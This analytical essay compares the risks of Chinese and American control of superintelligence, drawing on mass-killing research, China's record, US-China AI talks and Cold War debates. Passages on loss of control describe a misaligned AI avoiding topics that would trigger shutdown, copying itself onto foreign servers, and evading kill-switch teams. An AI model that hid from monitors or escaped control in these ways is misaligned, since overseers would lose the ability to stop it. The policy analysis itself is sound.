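Harff (2003), in *No Lessons Learned from the Holocaust?*, asked a narrower question. When a country is already in a civil war or its regime is collapsing, what makes mass murder likely? She compared 35 such crises that led to genocide or *politicide*, the destruction of a group because of its political opposition, with 91 that did not. All of them began between 1955 and 1997. Six risk factors told the two kinds of crisis apart about 74% of the time:

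| Risk factor | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| Autocratic government | 3.50 |
| Earlier genocide or politicide | 3.39 |
| Little foreign trade | 2.58 |
| Rulers drawn from an ethnic minority | 2.56 |
| Exclusionary ideology | 2.55 |
| More upheaval in the past 15 years | 1.70 |

An odds ratio of 3.5 means that, with the other factors held equal, the odds of mass murder were three and a half times as high in autocracies as in democracies. An exclusionary ideology justifies persecuting or eliminating whole categories of people.

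At least two of these factors apply to China, which is an autocracy and has committed politicide before. Harff also classed its ideology as exclusionary through 1998. With these three factors alone, her equation gives a 46% chance of mass murder, or 20% without the earlier politicide. But these figures are for countries already in a civil war or a collapse, and China is in neither. Her equation also gave a high risk for a Chinese crisis in 1988 that did not lead to genocide or politicide.

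Such percentages are not very reliable as forecasts. Hazlett (2011), in *New Lessons Learned?*, reassessed Harff's model with more than ten years of new data and concluded that it could not produce a usable forecast without adjustments. Harff's more durable finding may be that all but one of the 37 genocides and politicides on her list happened during or just after a political upheaval.

Civil wars are dangerous partly because it is hard to tell fighters from civilians. Guerrillas often rely on local people for supplies, so a government that can't defeat them directly may attack the people who support them. *Draining the Sea* (Valentino, Huth and Balch-Lindsay, 2004), a study of 147 wars between 1945 and 2000, found that mass killing was significantly more likely in guerrilla wars than in other wars, especially if the guerrillas had strong local support or posed a major military threat.

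A serious enough threat can have this effect on a democracy too. In 1989 a Marxist movement in Sri Lanka was close to military victory and refused to negotiate. The elected government let its army act as it chose, and death squads killed young men across the poor rural areas where most of the movement's supporters lived. Harff puts the number of victims at 13,000 to 30,000. The killings stopped once the army had destroyed the movement's leadership and terrorised its supporters into passivity.

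In wars between states, democracy appears to offer civilians no protection. *Restraint or Propellant?* (Downes, 2007) found that democracies were significantly more likely than other states to kill over 50,000 noncombatants in the interstate wars of 1900 to 2003. His earlier study, *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures* (2006), identified two main motives for attacking civilians. A state may be desperate to win or to limit its own losses, as Britain was when it tried to starve Germany during the First World War, or it may want to annex land and fear that the inhabitants will rebel.

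Regime type therefore predicts how a government treats its own people better than how it treats foreigners. War and threat predict when killing starts better than regime type does. This is mildly reassuring about a state with a decisive advantage, since nobody could threaten it. But a government that feels safe may also have fewer reasons to refrain from killing.

### How states have used overwhelming power

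In some lopsided wars, the stronger side has been comparatively restrained. Downes argues in *Targeting Civilians in War* that the United States could avoid targeting civilians in Iraq in 1991 and 2003 because it won quickly against a much weaker army. Civilians died in both campaigns, but killing them was not the aim. A state with superintelligence could presumably win even faster.

Colonial wars are a much more worrying precedent. *Civilized Barbarism* (MacDonald 2023) compiles data on 193 colonial wars from 1816 to 2003. Colonial powers targeted civilians in 76% of them, compared with 31% for states in interstate wars. Mass killing occurred in 12% of the colonial cases and 6% of the interstate ones. MacDonald also cites an estimate that wars of colonial expansion alone killed 25 to 30 million people, 95% of them civilians. Britain, whose government answered to a parliament, fought almost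 40% of the colonial wars in the data.

These empires usually had better weapons than the people they fought, but they often had few officials, knew little about the people they ruled, and struggled to find rebels. MacDonald estimates that guerrilla tactics made a colonial power 18 percentage points more likely to target civilians. Relying on local rulers and their militias added 34 points, and the presence of European settlers added 61. Where colonial officials governed directly, they had more control over their forces and could limit abuses. A superintelligence would give its controller excellent information and perfectly disciplined forces, so it might remove some of the conditions that made colonial rule violent.

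A decisive advantage would not remove contempt as a motive for killing. MacDonald estimates that colonial powers were 46 percentage points more likely to target civilians when their opponents were of a different race, although this result was less robust than his others. In 1855 the British East India Company destroyed the villages of the Santal people in Bengal, who had fought as guerrillas, and its governor general wrote that the Santals had "ceased to deserve mercy". Nine years earlier the Company had fought the Sikhs, whose army met it in open battle. British officers praised the Sikhs' courage, and the two sides exchanged prisoners.

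The American nuclear monopoly looks like a closer parallel. From 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949, only the United States had atomic bombs. It used two on Japan, killing more than 100,000 people, but used no more after that, even when the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948. This shows that a government can hold back from using such a weapon against a hostile rival that lacks it.

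But the American nuclear monopoly was not a decisive strategic advantage. The United States had only about 50 atomic bombs in mid-1948, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe in response to an attack. American leaders held back partly because a war would have been long and destructive. A state with a superintelligence might not have that reason to hold back.

The American public might not insist on restraint either. In a survey experiment published in 2017, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans to imagine a war with Iran in which an invasion would kill 20,000 American soldiers. Around 60% said they would approve of a nuclear strike on an Iranian city instead, even if it killed two million civilians. People may answer such questions less carefully than presidents make decisions. The strike in the survey was also meant to save soldiers' lives, and a state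 with an army of obedient machines would not have that reason.

### Killing and repression in China

Harff's list includes two Chinese episodes. China killed about 65,000 people when it crushed an uprising in Tibet in 1959, and 400,000 to 850,000 people died in political killings during the Cultural Revolution, between 1966 and 1975. The list begins in 1955, so it leaves out the executions that followed the Communist victory of 1949, which Mao later put at about 700,000.

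It also leaves out the famine of 1959 to 1961, the greatest disaster of Mao's rule. Officials reported imaginary harvests, and the state took grain from peasants who were already starving. Estimates of the death toll range from about 15 million to 45 million or more. The historian Frank Dikötter, whose estimate is at the high end, thinks that officials and militias beat or tortured at least 2.5 million people to death. Most of the other victims died because the government took their food and refused to admit its mistake, rather than because it wanted them dead. Harff counts only deliberate campaigns to destroy a group, whereas Rummel's definition can include deaths from reckless indifference.

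The Chinese government has killed far fewer people since Mao's death in 1976 than it did under him. Its troops shot protesters in Beijing in 1989, but they killed hundreds or low thousands. The Communist Party stayed in power throughout, so its rule can evidently involve either enormous loss of life or comparatively little.

Xinjiang is the best recent evidence about how the Party treats people it regards as a threat. From 2017 it detained perhaps a million or more Uyghurs and members of other Muslim minorities, put the region under intensive surveillance and sharply reduced Uyghur births. In 2022 the UN human rights office found that the detentions might amount to crimes against humanity. The US government calls the campaign genocide. The UN Genocide Convention covers measures to prevent births within a group, so a state can commit genocide without mass killing. There is no evidence of killing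 on anything like the scale of the detentions.

China watched people from a minority it feared, detained them and tried to change how they thought. A government with less surveillance and fewer police might have massacred them instead. This suggests that better means of control can take the place of mass killing, but it is also a small-scale example of the subjugation that some people fear.

### China's record abroad

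The blogger Arjun Panickssery, in *China Derangement Syndrome*, argues that Americans who fear a Chinese conquest are attributing their own country's ambitions to China. The United States has tried to spread its form of government around the world. China, he says, has little history of that kind of crusade. He gives several pieces of evidence:

- China has one foreign military base, in Djibouti, and one mutual-defence treaty, with North Korea. America has over 700 bases and many allies.
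- China has settled most of its border disputes in central and southeast Asia peacefully, often taking less than half of the disputed land.
- China has promised never to be the first to use nuclear weapons, under any circumstances. Panickssery says that no other nuclear power has made an equally unconditional promise.

His historical claims are too strong. He writes that, as far as he can tell, China has never attacked a country it did not border or tried to overthrow a foreign government covertly. But a Chinese fleet fought a war in what is now Sri Lanka in the early 15th century, and China under Mao armed communist rebels in Burma and elsewhere in Southeast Asia. Since 1949 China has also fought the United States and its allies in the Korean War, as well as India (1962), the Soviet Union (1969) and Vietnam (1979). But it has not fought a full-scale war since 1979, and the United States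 has fought several.

Attacking only neighbours also offers limited reassurance, since each conquest brings new neighbours. A more serious problem is that the essay does not mention Taiwan, which China threatens to take by force. A defender of Panickssery could reply that Beijing regards Taiwan as part of China, so a war there would not show that it wanted to conquer anyone else. That may be true, but it would not make Taiwan's 23 million people any safer.

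Panickssery raises the best objection to his own argument. In 1895 a European might have dismissed American industrialisation because the United States had almost no army and had barely left its own continent. Soon afterwards America was dismantling European empires. If countries tend to become aggressive as they become powerful, China's past behaviour may reflect weakness. Such a change can also be deadly for civilians. America took the Philippines from Spain in 1898, and in 1906 its troops slaughtered about 600 people at Bud Dajo, including women and children, a massacre that MacDonald mentions.

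It is hard to tell whether China has been peaceful by inclination or because it was weak. For the past 40 years, peaceful trade made China rich and war would have put that wealth at risk, so an ambitious government and a contented one would both have avoided war. One reader told Panickssery that if China had a monopoly on superintelligence and could take over the world easily, with almost no losses, "obviously they would do so". That is too confident, since many states have left weak neighbours alone. But China's past behaviour cannot rule out such a takeover, because its incentives were very different.

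The no-first-use promise is weak evidence for the same reason. China made it in 1964, when it had just tested its first bomb and could not have won a nuclear war with anyone. It has kept the promise, but its arsenal is growing quickly. The Pentagon estimated that China had just over 200 warheads in 2020 and more than 600 in 2024, and expected it to have more than 1,000 by 2030. A larger arsenal does not break the promise, and might only be meant to survive an American attack. The promise also does not cover drones, engineered viruses or whatever weapons a superintelligence might invent.

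Promises of this kind have a poor record. In *Covenants Without the Sword*, Valentino, Huth and Croco (2006) studied all interstate wars from 1900 to 2003 and found no evidence that countries deliberately killed fewer civilians if they had signed the Hague or Geneva Conventions, which are meant to protect civilians.

### How superintelligence would change the reasons to kill

A decisive advantage would affect each of the usual motives for mass killing differently:

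| Past motive | What might happen to it |
|---|---|
| Fighters hide among civilians | It weakens, because an AI could find the fighters |
| The state is losing a war or wants to save its soldiers | It weakens, because machines fight and victory is not in doubt |
| The state wants land and fears a revolt | It partly remains. A revolt would be hopeless, but the inhabitants might still be in the way |
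| Leaders hate or despise a group | It remains, and leaders face fewer obstacles |
| Rulers don't want to share wealth | It could grow or disappear |

The last and least obvious motive is to share government revenue with fewer people. In a mathematical model by Esteban and colleagues, one group controls the government and must spend some of the revenue on another group, in proportion to that group's size. Killing some of the other group leaves the rulers with fewer people to share with, but it also reduces tax revenue.

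Let *T* be the government's revenue from taxing people's work, and *R* its revenue from sources that need few workers, such as oil. Let *s* be how much the rulers must give each member of the other group, as a fraction of an equal share. Killing can pay only if:

*sR* > (1 − *s*)*T*

Suppose taxes bring in ten times as much as oil. Killing can then pay only if the rulers must give the other group more than about 91% of an equal share. Now suppose an AI economy runs almost without human workers and brings in 100 times as much as taxes on people. The threshold falls to about 1%. A ruler who owed people even a small part of the new wealth could then gain by getting rid of them. (The condition is necessary but not sufficient, so killing might still not pay.)

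Some evidence supports this part of the model. In the data from 1960 to 2007, mass killings were more likely in countries where oil production was large relative to the economy. The model also assumes that outsiders will intervene if rulers kill more than a certain number of people, but a state with a decisive advantage would not have to worry about intervention.

Superintelligence could also weaken the incentive to kill by reducing *s*. Rulers usually share wealth because they need people's cooperation or fear a revolt. If they had no such need or fear, *s* could fall to zero, and killing people would no longer save any money. But people who could not earn a living and got nothing from the government might still starve. This would be closer to the famine of 1959 to 1961 than to a planned massacre. It could also happen gradually, for example if power stations and data centres took up more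 and more farmland.

The model also leaves out generosity, which Herd expects a secure ruler could show while giving up almost nothing. In the model, rulers want only resources for their own group. That simplification is reasonable for a struggle over oil money, but perhaps not for a ruler who already has more than he could ever use.

Several restraints on mass killing would also weaken. The state would no longer fear nuclear retaliation. It might not need foreign trade, and in Harff's study countries with little trade were more likely to turn a crisis into mass murder. It would not need willing soldiers either. In 1989 a Chinese general, Xu Qinxian, refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The government found other officers who would, but a ruler who relied on soldiers to kill millions of people would need many more of them to cooperate.

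But the same machines would make it easier to control people without killing them. A government that could find every organiser and block every weapon would gain little security by killing everyone it distrusted, so it would have less reason to destroy a whole community. It would kill less often to keep control, but it could more easily kill out of hatred, ideology or convenience.

The danger may be greatest before the advantage is secure, even if the state would show restraint after victory. A state that was ahead might have only months before its rival caught up or attacked, and the rival might still have hundreds of usable warheads. The leading state would then have the motives that Downes found in past wars, including desperation. A cyberattack that disabled the warheads might kill few people, but a nuclear strike against them could kill millions, and retaliation with any it missed could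 kill millions more.

### How far the evidence can be stretched

Subjugation with selective killing therefore seems more likely than an attempt to exterminate most of humanity. China's recent leaders have mostly preferred control to killing, and a decisive advantage would strengthen their control and weaken most of the strategic reasons for massacres. The most likely victims would be people who resisted, groups that the leadership already treated as enemies, and people caught in a war over the advantage. China might also leave most foreigners alone, although its record provides less evidence about this because it has never been able to dominate them.

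A leader who faces no outside threat can still be threatened by his colleagues. Mao launched the Cultural Revolution when no armed opponent threatened the Party, partly to destroy rivals within it. Harff attributes ideological mass killings of this kind to struggles over who will rule. A superintelligence that obeyed the leadership would not end such struggles, and they might become fiercer if the winner would control everything.

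China's history also gives a crude sense of scale. The Cultural Revolution killed roughly 0.05% to 0.1% of China's population, equivalent to about four to nine million people in today's world. The Great Leap Forward famine killed perhaps 2% to 7%, equivalent to roughly 190 to 560 million people. By this measure, a reckless world government would be far more dangerous than a murderous one, unless the murderous one went well beyond anything in China's past. OscarD hopes that a superintelligence would prevent such blunders, but that depends on leaders wanting to know the truth and caring whether people starve.

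None of the datasets includes a ruler who could kill everyone without help and without fear of punishment. They record what happened when governments were threatened, so they can't show what a government would do if all threats disappeared for good. It is therefore hard to justify a very low estimate of the probability of extermination. Even a 1% chance that a regime would kill half of the world's 8.2 billion people means 41 million expected deaths, about as many as the higher estimates for China's famine.

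It is also unclear how much safer foreigners would be under American control. Elections and courts give Americans some protection from their own government, and regime type predicts whether governments kill their own citizens better than it predicts other kinds of killing. If America used a superintelligence to rule other countries, people there would have no vote in American elections. Their position would be closer to that of the people in the colonial wars MacDonald discusses than to that of American citizens.

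## Whether China or the United States is likelier to prevent loss of control

A state can only decide whether to kill with a superintelligence if it keeps control of it, and China's leaders have an unusually strong reason to do so. The Communist Party has spent decades making sure that no army, company or movement can challenge it. An escaped superintelligence could end its rule, so on this argument, the more the Party cares about keeping power, the more it can be trusted to stop an AI from escaping.

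The argument draws on *Xi Jinping's paranoid approach to AGI, debt crisis, & Politburo politics*, a May 2025 conversation between the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Victor Shih, an expert on Chinese elite politics at the University of California San Diego. Shih pointed to a Davos speech by Ding Xuexiang, the vice premier who would probably oversee any large Chinese AI project. He paraphrased Ding as saying that China should invest in AI but could not go all out without knowing what the brakes were. Shih expected the Party to appoint people in every agency and company using AI who could stop it if necessary. He was "all but certain" that somebody at DeepSeek could already shut down its AI, because every major Chinese internet company has a team that can do so.

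But Shih was mostly describing a fear of people. He said the Party worries that somebody, perhaps one of its own members, will use AI to usurp its power. When Patel asked what would make someone shut an AI down, Shih's example was an AI producing material about Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement, faster than censors could control it. A misaligned AI that was planning to escape would have good reason to avoid that subject.

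To prevent loss of control, a state has to notice the danger in time and then stop the system. Its chance of success is the chance of noticing multiplied by the chance of stopping the system after noticing. Suppose China had a 30% chance of noticing and an 80% chance of then stopping the system, while the United States had chances of 60% and 50%. China would succeed 24% of the time and the United States 30%. These numbers are invented, but they show how a government that was very willing to stop a dangerous system could still do worse. Shih's account is a reason to expect that China would be likely to stop a system once it noticed the danger, but it is much weaker evidence about whether China would notice in time.

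### Signs that China would use the brakes

Chinese officials now talk explicitly about loss of control. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found growing concern about it in version 2.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework. Two organisations under the Cyberspace Administration, the country's most powerful internet regulator, released that version. The framework is not binding, but it could preview technical standards and perhaps regulations. Version 3.0 followed in September 2026. That month, Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* reported that the country's AI regulator had warned about loss of control.

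Xi Jinping spoke about loss of control at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' reactions, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies calls this his first known mention of loss of control specific to AI. She doubts that it shows concern about alignment as safety researchers understand it. Chinese officials have long wanted technology to be "controllable", which can mean politically obedient, secure against hackers or made in China. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, a consultancy, sees a real shift in emphasis but suggests that Beijing's motive is to look responsible to the countries it hopes will use Chinese models, now that these are close to the frontier. She notes that China still imposes only modest requirements on the underlying models.

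The state's tests are better evidence than its speeches. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government think tank, launched a safety benchmark in 2024 with topics such as "appeal for power". The newsletter ChinAI pointed out that the academy's update for early 2025 reported only on hallucination, the tendency of models to make things up. In February 2026 the academy added deception, self-awareness and loss of control to the benchmark, according to AI Safety in China. These additions are progress, provided the academy publishes the results this time.

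The employees who can shut down China's models are also a weaker safeguard than they sound. Companies employ them to stop forbidden content, which takes political judgement but not much understanding of how a model might deceive its developers. They can only switch off computers their company controls. Because China's best models are mostly open-weight, nobody at DeepSeek or Moonshot could stop a copy running abroad. Kendra Schaefer, a technology analyst, writes in the same forum that Xi's speech showed China was not ready to abandon open source, despite the safety concerns. A government that put control above everything else would probably have stopped its companies from publishing their strongest models by now.

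Chinese courts have also ruled in favour of workers whose employers replaced them with AI, and the government has publicised the rulings. This is weak evidence that China is willing to slow AI development to prevent loss of control. If a company can't dismiss the workers an AI replaces, it has less reason to buy the AI, and developers earn less. But a government afraid of unemployment and protests would want these rulings even if it had never heard of misalignment. The rulings also restrict companies that use AI, and a laboratory could train a superintelligence without replacing any workers.

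China has also bought few of Nvidia's H200 chips, even though Washington now permits licensed sales. A country desperate to reach superintelligence first would presumably buy every chip it could. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, gives a simpler explanation from the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who attributes the low orders to China's attempt to build its own chip industry. National pride may also have played a part. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #62* reported in 2025 that China had reversed course on buying an earlier Nvidia chip, the H20, after comments by the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick.

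Events since then favour the industrial explanation. Chinese companies have rented so much advanced American computing power abroad that the November 2026 licensing rule could delay their next models. Beijing could have stopped the rentals if it had wanted to slow AI down.

### Whether bad news would reach the top

Shih gives the best reasons for doubting that China would notice the danger in time. He told Patel that Xi now makes most important decisions in small groups where nearly everyone else is his subordinate and nobody dares to disagree. Officials who seem slow to comply risk being purged. Shih also said that the Party's instinct to protect its power repeatedly produces bad policy. For example, the Party will accept worse public health if the better policy would make scientists more independent. Alignment research needs people who are free to report that a prized national project is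 unsafe, and the Party might see that freedom as a threat.

The Soviet Union had a way to shut down the reactor at Chernobyl in an emergency, but the operators didn't know that using it could make things worse. In 1983, tests at another plant had revealed that inserting the control rods could briefly increase the power of that type of reactor. The authorities did not fix the flaw or make sure that operators elsewhere understood it. When the operators at Chernobyl pressed the emergency shutdown button three years later, the rods helped to destroy the reactor.

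China's response to COVID-19 combined poor detection with decisive action. In early January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned his colleagues about the new disease. Officials did not publicly confirm that it was spreading between people until 20 January. Three days later they locked down the city of 11 million. Few governments could have done that so fast, but the virus had already spread beyond Wuhan. A lockdown would likewise fail to contain an AI that had already copied itself onto foreign servers.

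Democracies ignore warnings too. In 1986, the same year as Chernobyl, American engineers advised against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in cold weather. Managers overruled them, and seven astronauts died. Within months, a public commission established what had happened. Such openness is very effective at preventing a second accident, but it is less useful if the first accident is a superintelligence escaping.

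A Chinese engineer worried about misalignment could be punished for going public, and so would have to warn the authorities privately and hope to reach someone willing to listen. This could work if the country's leaders took misalignment seriously, but an official who had promised them a breakthrough would still be tempted not to pass the warning on.

Chinese laboratories also started safety research later, though they are catching up. Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* reports that Chinese researchers published a couple of AI safety papers a month in 2023 and 50–60 a month by mid-2026. Much of their work builds on research by groups such as METR, Redwood Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, and one big Chinese technology company has an AI agent that reports daily on American discussions of AI safety. China can therefore borrow much of what it hasn't discovered itself.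 Borrowing would be harder if American companies kept their best alignment methods secret, or if a method worked only on the model it was designed for.

The effect of being behind on safety is less clear. A laboratory trying to catch up may skip tests, and the latest American restrictions increase that temptation. But if AI becomes dangerous at a particular level of capability, the leader reaches that level first. A country seven months behind might see its rival's near-disasters before it could have its own. This advantage disappears if the rival hides them, or if the first disaster leaves no chance of recovery.

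### The same tests applied to America

The US federal government is at least as reluctant as the Chinese government to restrain AI. The Trump administration has cited competition as a reason not to regulate, and in November 2026 Bessent called for American laboratories to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. A federal institute tests advanced models, and some states have safety laws such as California's SB 53, but neither the testing nor the laws provide a procedure for stopping a model.

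In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development, but it has not become law. Polls have repeatedly found that Americans are wary of AI, so a politician could win votes by slowing it down. But voters who object to AI because of jobs or a data centre near their homes may not care how well a laboratory tests for deception. Slowing AI also has well-funded opponents. The Center for AI Safety reported in 2025 that Silicon Valley executives and investors were putting more than $100 million into pro-AI political campaigning.

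For now, slowing AI development is mostly up to the companies, and their record is mixed. In early 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge not to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. That September, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), Amodei announced a precautionary slowdown, and Sam Altman said OpenAI was also scaling back development. Altman wrote that no amount of competitive pressure "should justify recklessness". Both companies have since released new flagship models. Companies can easily abandon a voluntary slowdown, and Amodei warned in the same announcement that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead.

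America's real advantage is that bad news is more likely to become public. An Anthropic researcher resigned in protest in September 2026, and another, while still working there, publicly put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at 10%. An employee of a leading Chinese laboratory would take a much greater risk by saying so. Rendall and colleagues could cite investigations of the hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face because outsiders could learn about it. But a warning doesn't oblige anyone to act. According to ABC News, Trump played down the need to slow AI development in the same month as the resignation.

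America is probably more likely to notice that a system is escaping control, while China may be more likely to shut it down once its leaders are convinced. The American advantage seems somewhat more valuable, because a government has to notice the danger before it can stop it. That advantage would shrink if the American government moved the work into a secret military programme. There is no good evidence for a large difference between *p* and *q*, the respective chances that America and China would lose control of a superintelligence they had built. A difference of a few percentage points would matter to somebody who fears extinction above everything else, but it could easily be smaller than the effect of a race, which would raise both *p* and *q*.

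### Whether China is racing

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI policy at the University of Cambridge, has found that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence comes mainly from American actors. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2026 paper in which he and three co-authors describe technology companies and their allies as power brokers in the supposed race. Rendall and colleagues also quote Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, who wrote in August 2026 in favour of actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". A company that hopes to avoid regulation, or to get government help with electricity and data centres, has an interest in telling this story.

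That interest is a reason to check the story, but it doesn't make the story false. Investment figures support Ó hÉigeartaigh's view. Private investment in AI in 2025 came to about $286 billion in the United States and $12 billion in China. Adding $56 billion, a high estimate of Chinese government spending, would still leave China with less than a quarter of the American total. These figures may miss spending inside large companies and secret programmes. Even so, if China were straining to reach superintelligence first, the figures would probably be higher.

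Some signs point the other way. Xi met DeepSeek's founder and other technology executives in early 2025 and urged them to speed up. That September Eddie Wu, the head of Alibaba, called artificial superintelligence the ultimate goal. Shih said that Xi cares about technology mainly as part of the competition with the United States, and that winning matters to him personally. Shih also expected the government to help DeepSeek find chips, and said that data centres were going up quickly. In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3 to coincide with the conference where Xi spoke about loss of control.

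Most of this also fits the "fast follow" strategy that Scott Alexander described. But even a follower could end up racing. Chinese companies trying to match each American model will get close to superintelligence if the Americans do, whatever the Chinese government believes. And Xi could change the policy very quickly, since nobody around him would argue.

If China isn't racing yet, the United States has more freedom to slow down than its politicians usually suggest. It would still need a way to find out if China started racing, which is one reason for the two governments to talk.

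### What the two governments have agreed

The United States and China held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, with badly matched delegations. Washington sent technical experts while Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Going by Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China seems to have seen the dialogue partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, and the United States seems to have seen it as a specialised channel for managing risk. Later in 2024 the two countries agreed that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons. They did not formally discuss the risks of AI again for about two years.

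Donald Trump and Xi agreed to restart the talks when Trump visited China in May 2026. Bessent said the aim was to stop powerful models from spreading to "non-state actors", which could worry both governments even if every model obeyed its user. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* quotes several Chinese scholars who want the talks to also cover loss of control. One of them, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, proposed that the two sides share incident reports and methods for testing models, but warned that China would not accept a framework defined by the United States alone.

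China and the United States held their first round of talks on AI in September, as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The link to trade gives the talks regular meetings and senior officials, but it also means that a quarrel over tariffs could end them.

After a summit in Washington later that month, the two governments announced that they had established a dialogue on AI, with the next session due by November, and had agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but the name overstates their scope, since Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" for the whole technology. The Chinese government called them the "AI Dialogue" in its version of the announcement, which ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation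 On AI* (2026) also quotes.

The incident channel could still be useful. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University has warned that one country might mistake another's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack. If an American system escaped and began breaking into Chinese power stations, a quick and believable call from Washington might prevent a war. The call would not bring the system back under control. Somebody in Washington would also have to know about the escape and be willing to admit it.

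Before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said he also hoped to exchange standards for testing large models, according to *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (凤凰网, 2026). Shared tests would address the weakest part of China's defences, its ability to notice a problem. They would also help America, because either country would find it harder to dismiss a result as propaganda if both had checked it.

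Bessent afterwards stressed a military achievement, telling CNBC that both leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this would work. Each government would have to take the other's word for it, since an inspector can't easily tell whether an officer made a decision or just approved what a machine recommended. The agreement also doesn't cover an AI that escapes from a company's data centre, because no military decision is involved.

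Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that the United States and China both want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami, where they still have to settle tariff cuts and a trade truce.

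## Whether subjugation is better or worse than extinction

A government that refuses to slow AI development because China might win is treating Chinese rule as a disaster on the scale of losing control of its own AI. People argued over a similar comparison during the Cold War, when many in the West thought they might have to choose between nuclear war and communist rule. The opposing slogans were "better dead than Red" and "better Red than dead".

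### Russell, Hook and Jaspers

In 1958 the philosophers Bertrand Russell and Sidney Hook argued over this choice in the American magazine *The New Leader*. Russell was campaigning against nuclear weapons in Britain. Hook, an American, was a former Marxist who had become a fierce opponent of the Soviet Union.

According to Russell, in *The Autobiography of Bertrand Russell*, Hook thought Russian rule over the world would be so dreadful that human extinction would be better. Russell answered that nobody knows the future, and that it might be far better than the past as long as people survive. He gave the example of the Mongol emperors Genghis Khan, whose times he thought horrible, and Kublai Khan, whose times he thought admirable. He admitted that Hook could have found plenty of counterexamples, and that his own appeal to hope "was not a logical argument".

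The argument was better than Russell thought. Even if history shows no tendency for tyrannies to improve, subjugation has some chance of leading to a better world, while extinction has none. This is a reason to prefer subjugation, provided recovery is possible and life in the meantime is not too terrible.

In a symposium in *Partisan Review*, Hook (1962) wrote that the Cold War was about human freedom, including the freedom to say no to tyranny. But he called it "patently absurd" to think that the West could only choose between nuclear war and surrender. He expected Soviet leaders to avoid an all-out war as long as the West stayed strong, because they believed they could triumph without one. He also thought it dogmatic to predict that a nuclear war would destroy all life. So Hook was defending the risk of a war that might not have killed everyone as a way to avoid subjugation, while Russell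 was comparing subjugation with the end of humanity.

Hook warned that the West might end up "both Red and Dead". This could happen with AI if a rival state used a superintelligence to subjugate other countries and then lost control of it. People who had accepted foreign rule to survive might die anyway.

He also argued against the hope of recovery. Resistance to Hitler had depended on some countries remaining free or hostile to him. Communist dictatorships set up fake resistance movements to catch their opponents. Worst of all, a communist government with a monopoly on nuclear weapons could threaten to destroy any community that sheltered resisters. The community would then have the same reason to hand them over as it had once had to disarm. This is an early form of the argument about lock-in, with nuclear weapons suppressing resistance as Aschenbrenner expects robot police to do.

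Communist rule in Eastern Europe collapsed in 1989, and the Soviet Union broke up two years later. Millions of people who were under communism when Hook wrote lived to vote in free elections. This history favours Russell, but it doesn't refute Hook, because the Soviet Union never had a nuclear monopoly and much of the world stayed free. A world government with an obedient superintelligence would be closer to what Hook feared.

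Hook also made a moral argument, asking why anyone expected people to die fighting Hitler if fear of a terrible death justifies giving in to tyranny. But most of those people died so that others could live in freedom, and extinction would leave nobody to benefit. Someone can consistently believe that it is right to risk millions of lives for freedom but wrong to risk everyone's.

The German philosopher Karl Jaspers came closer to the position that Russell attributed to Hook. In *The Future of Mankind*, first published in German in 1958, he treated the atomic bomb and totalitarian rule as equally grave threats, because the bomb could end life and totalitarian rule could end everything that makes it worth living. He thought people could be justified in risking humanity's existence to preserve a life worth living, although he hoped they would change their politics enough to escape both dangers.

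Jaspers wrote from experience. He and his Jewish wife lived under Nazi rule for 12 years, and American troops reached their city in 1945 before the authorities could deport them. His life supports both sides of the argument because it shows how terrible subjugation can be and that survivors can recover, though the Jasperses needed a foreign army to free them.

The greatest difficulty for Jaspers is that no government can risk humanity's existence on behalf of its own citizens alone, because it would also be risking the lives of children, people in neutral countries and everyone who would rather live under a dictator than die. A person who prefers death to submission can usually still resist a dictatorship and take the consequences, whereas extinction leaves nobody a choice.

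Russell's opponents often treated his view as a lack of courage or loyalty. The Harvard Crimson's *Distinguished Dissenter* says the public saw him as "better red than dead" Bertie, a leader of communist sympathisers. But the American diplomat George Kennan, who had devised the policy of containing the Soviet Union, also said publicly that it was better to be Red than dead. *Civil Defense*, an article on nuclear shelters, replied that the United States had so far avoided both. Another contributor to *The Cold War and the West* (1962), the symposium that included Hook, rejected both slogans. He accepted that the choice might arise, but saw no point in making it while other courses remained open.

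That reply worked for the Cold War, which ended without a nuclear war or a Western surrender. It is also a good reply to the claim that America must either race or submit, as long as an agreement not to build a superintelligence is still possible. But a government might have to run one risk to reduce the other, so it still has to compare subjugation with extinction.

### What people told pollsters

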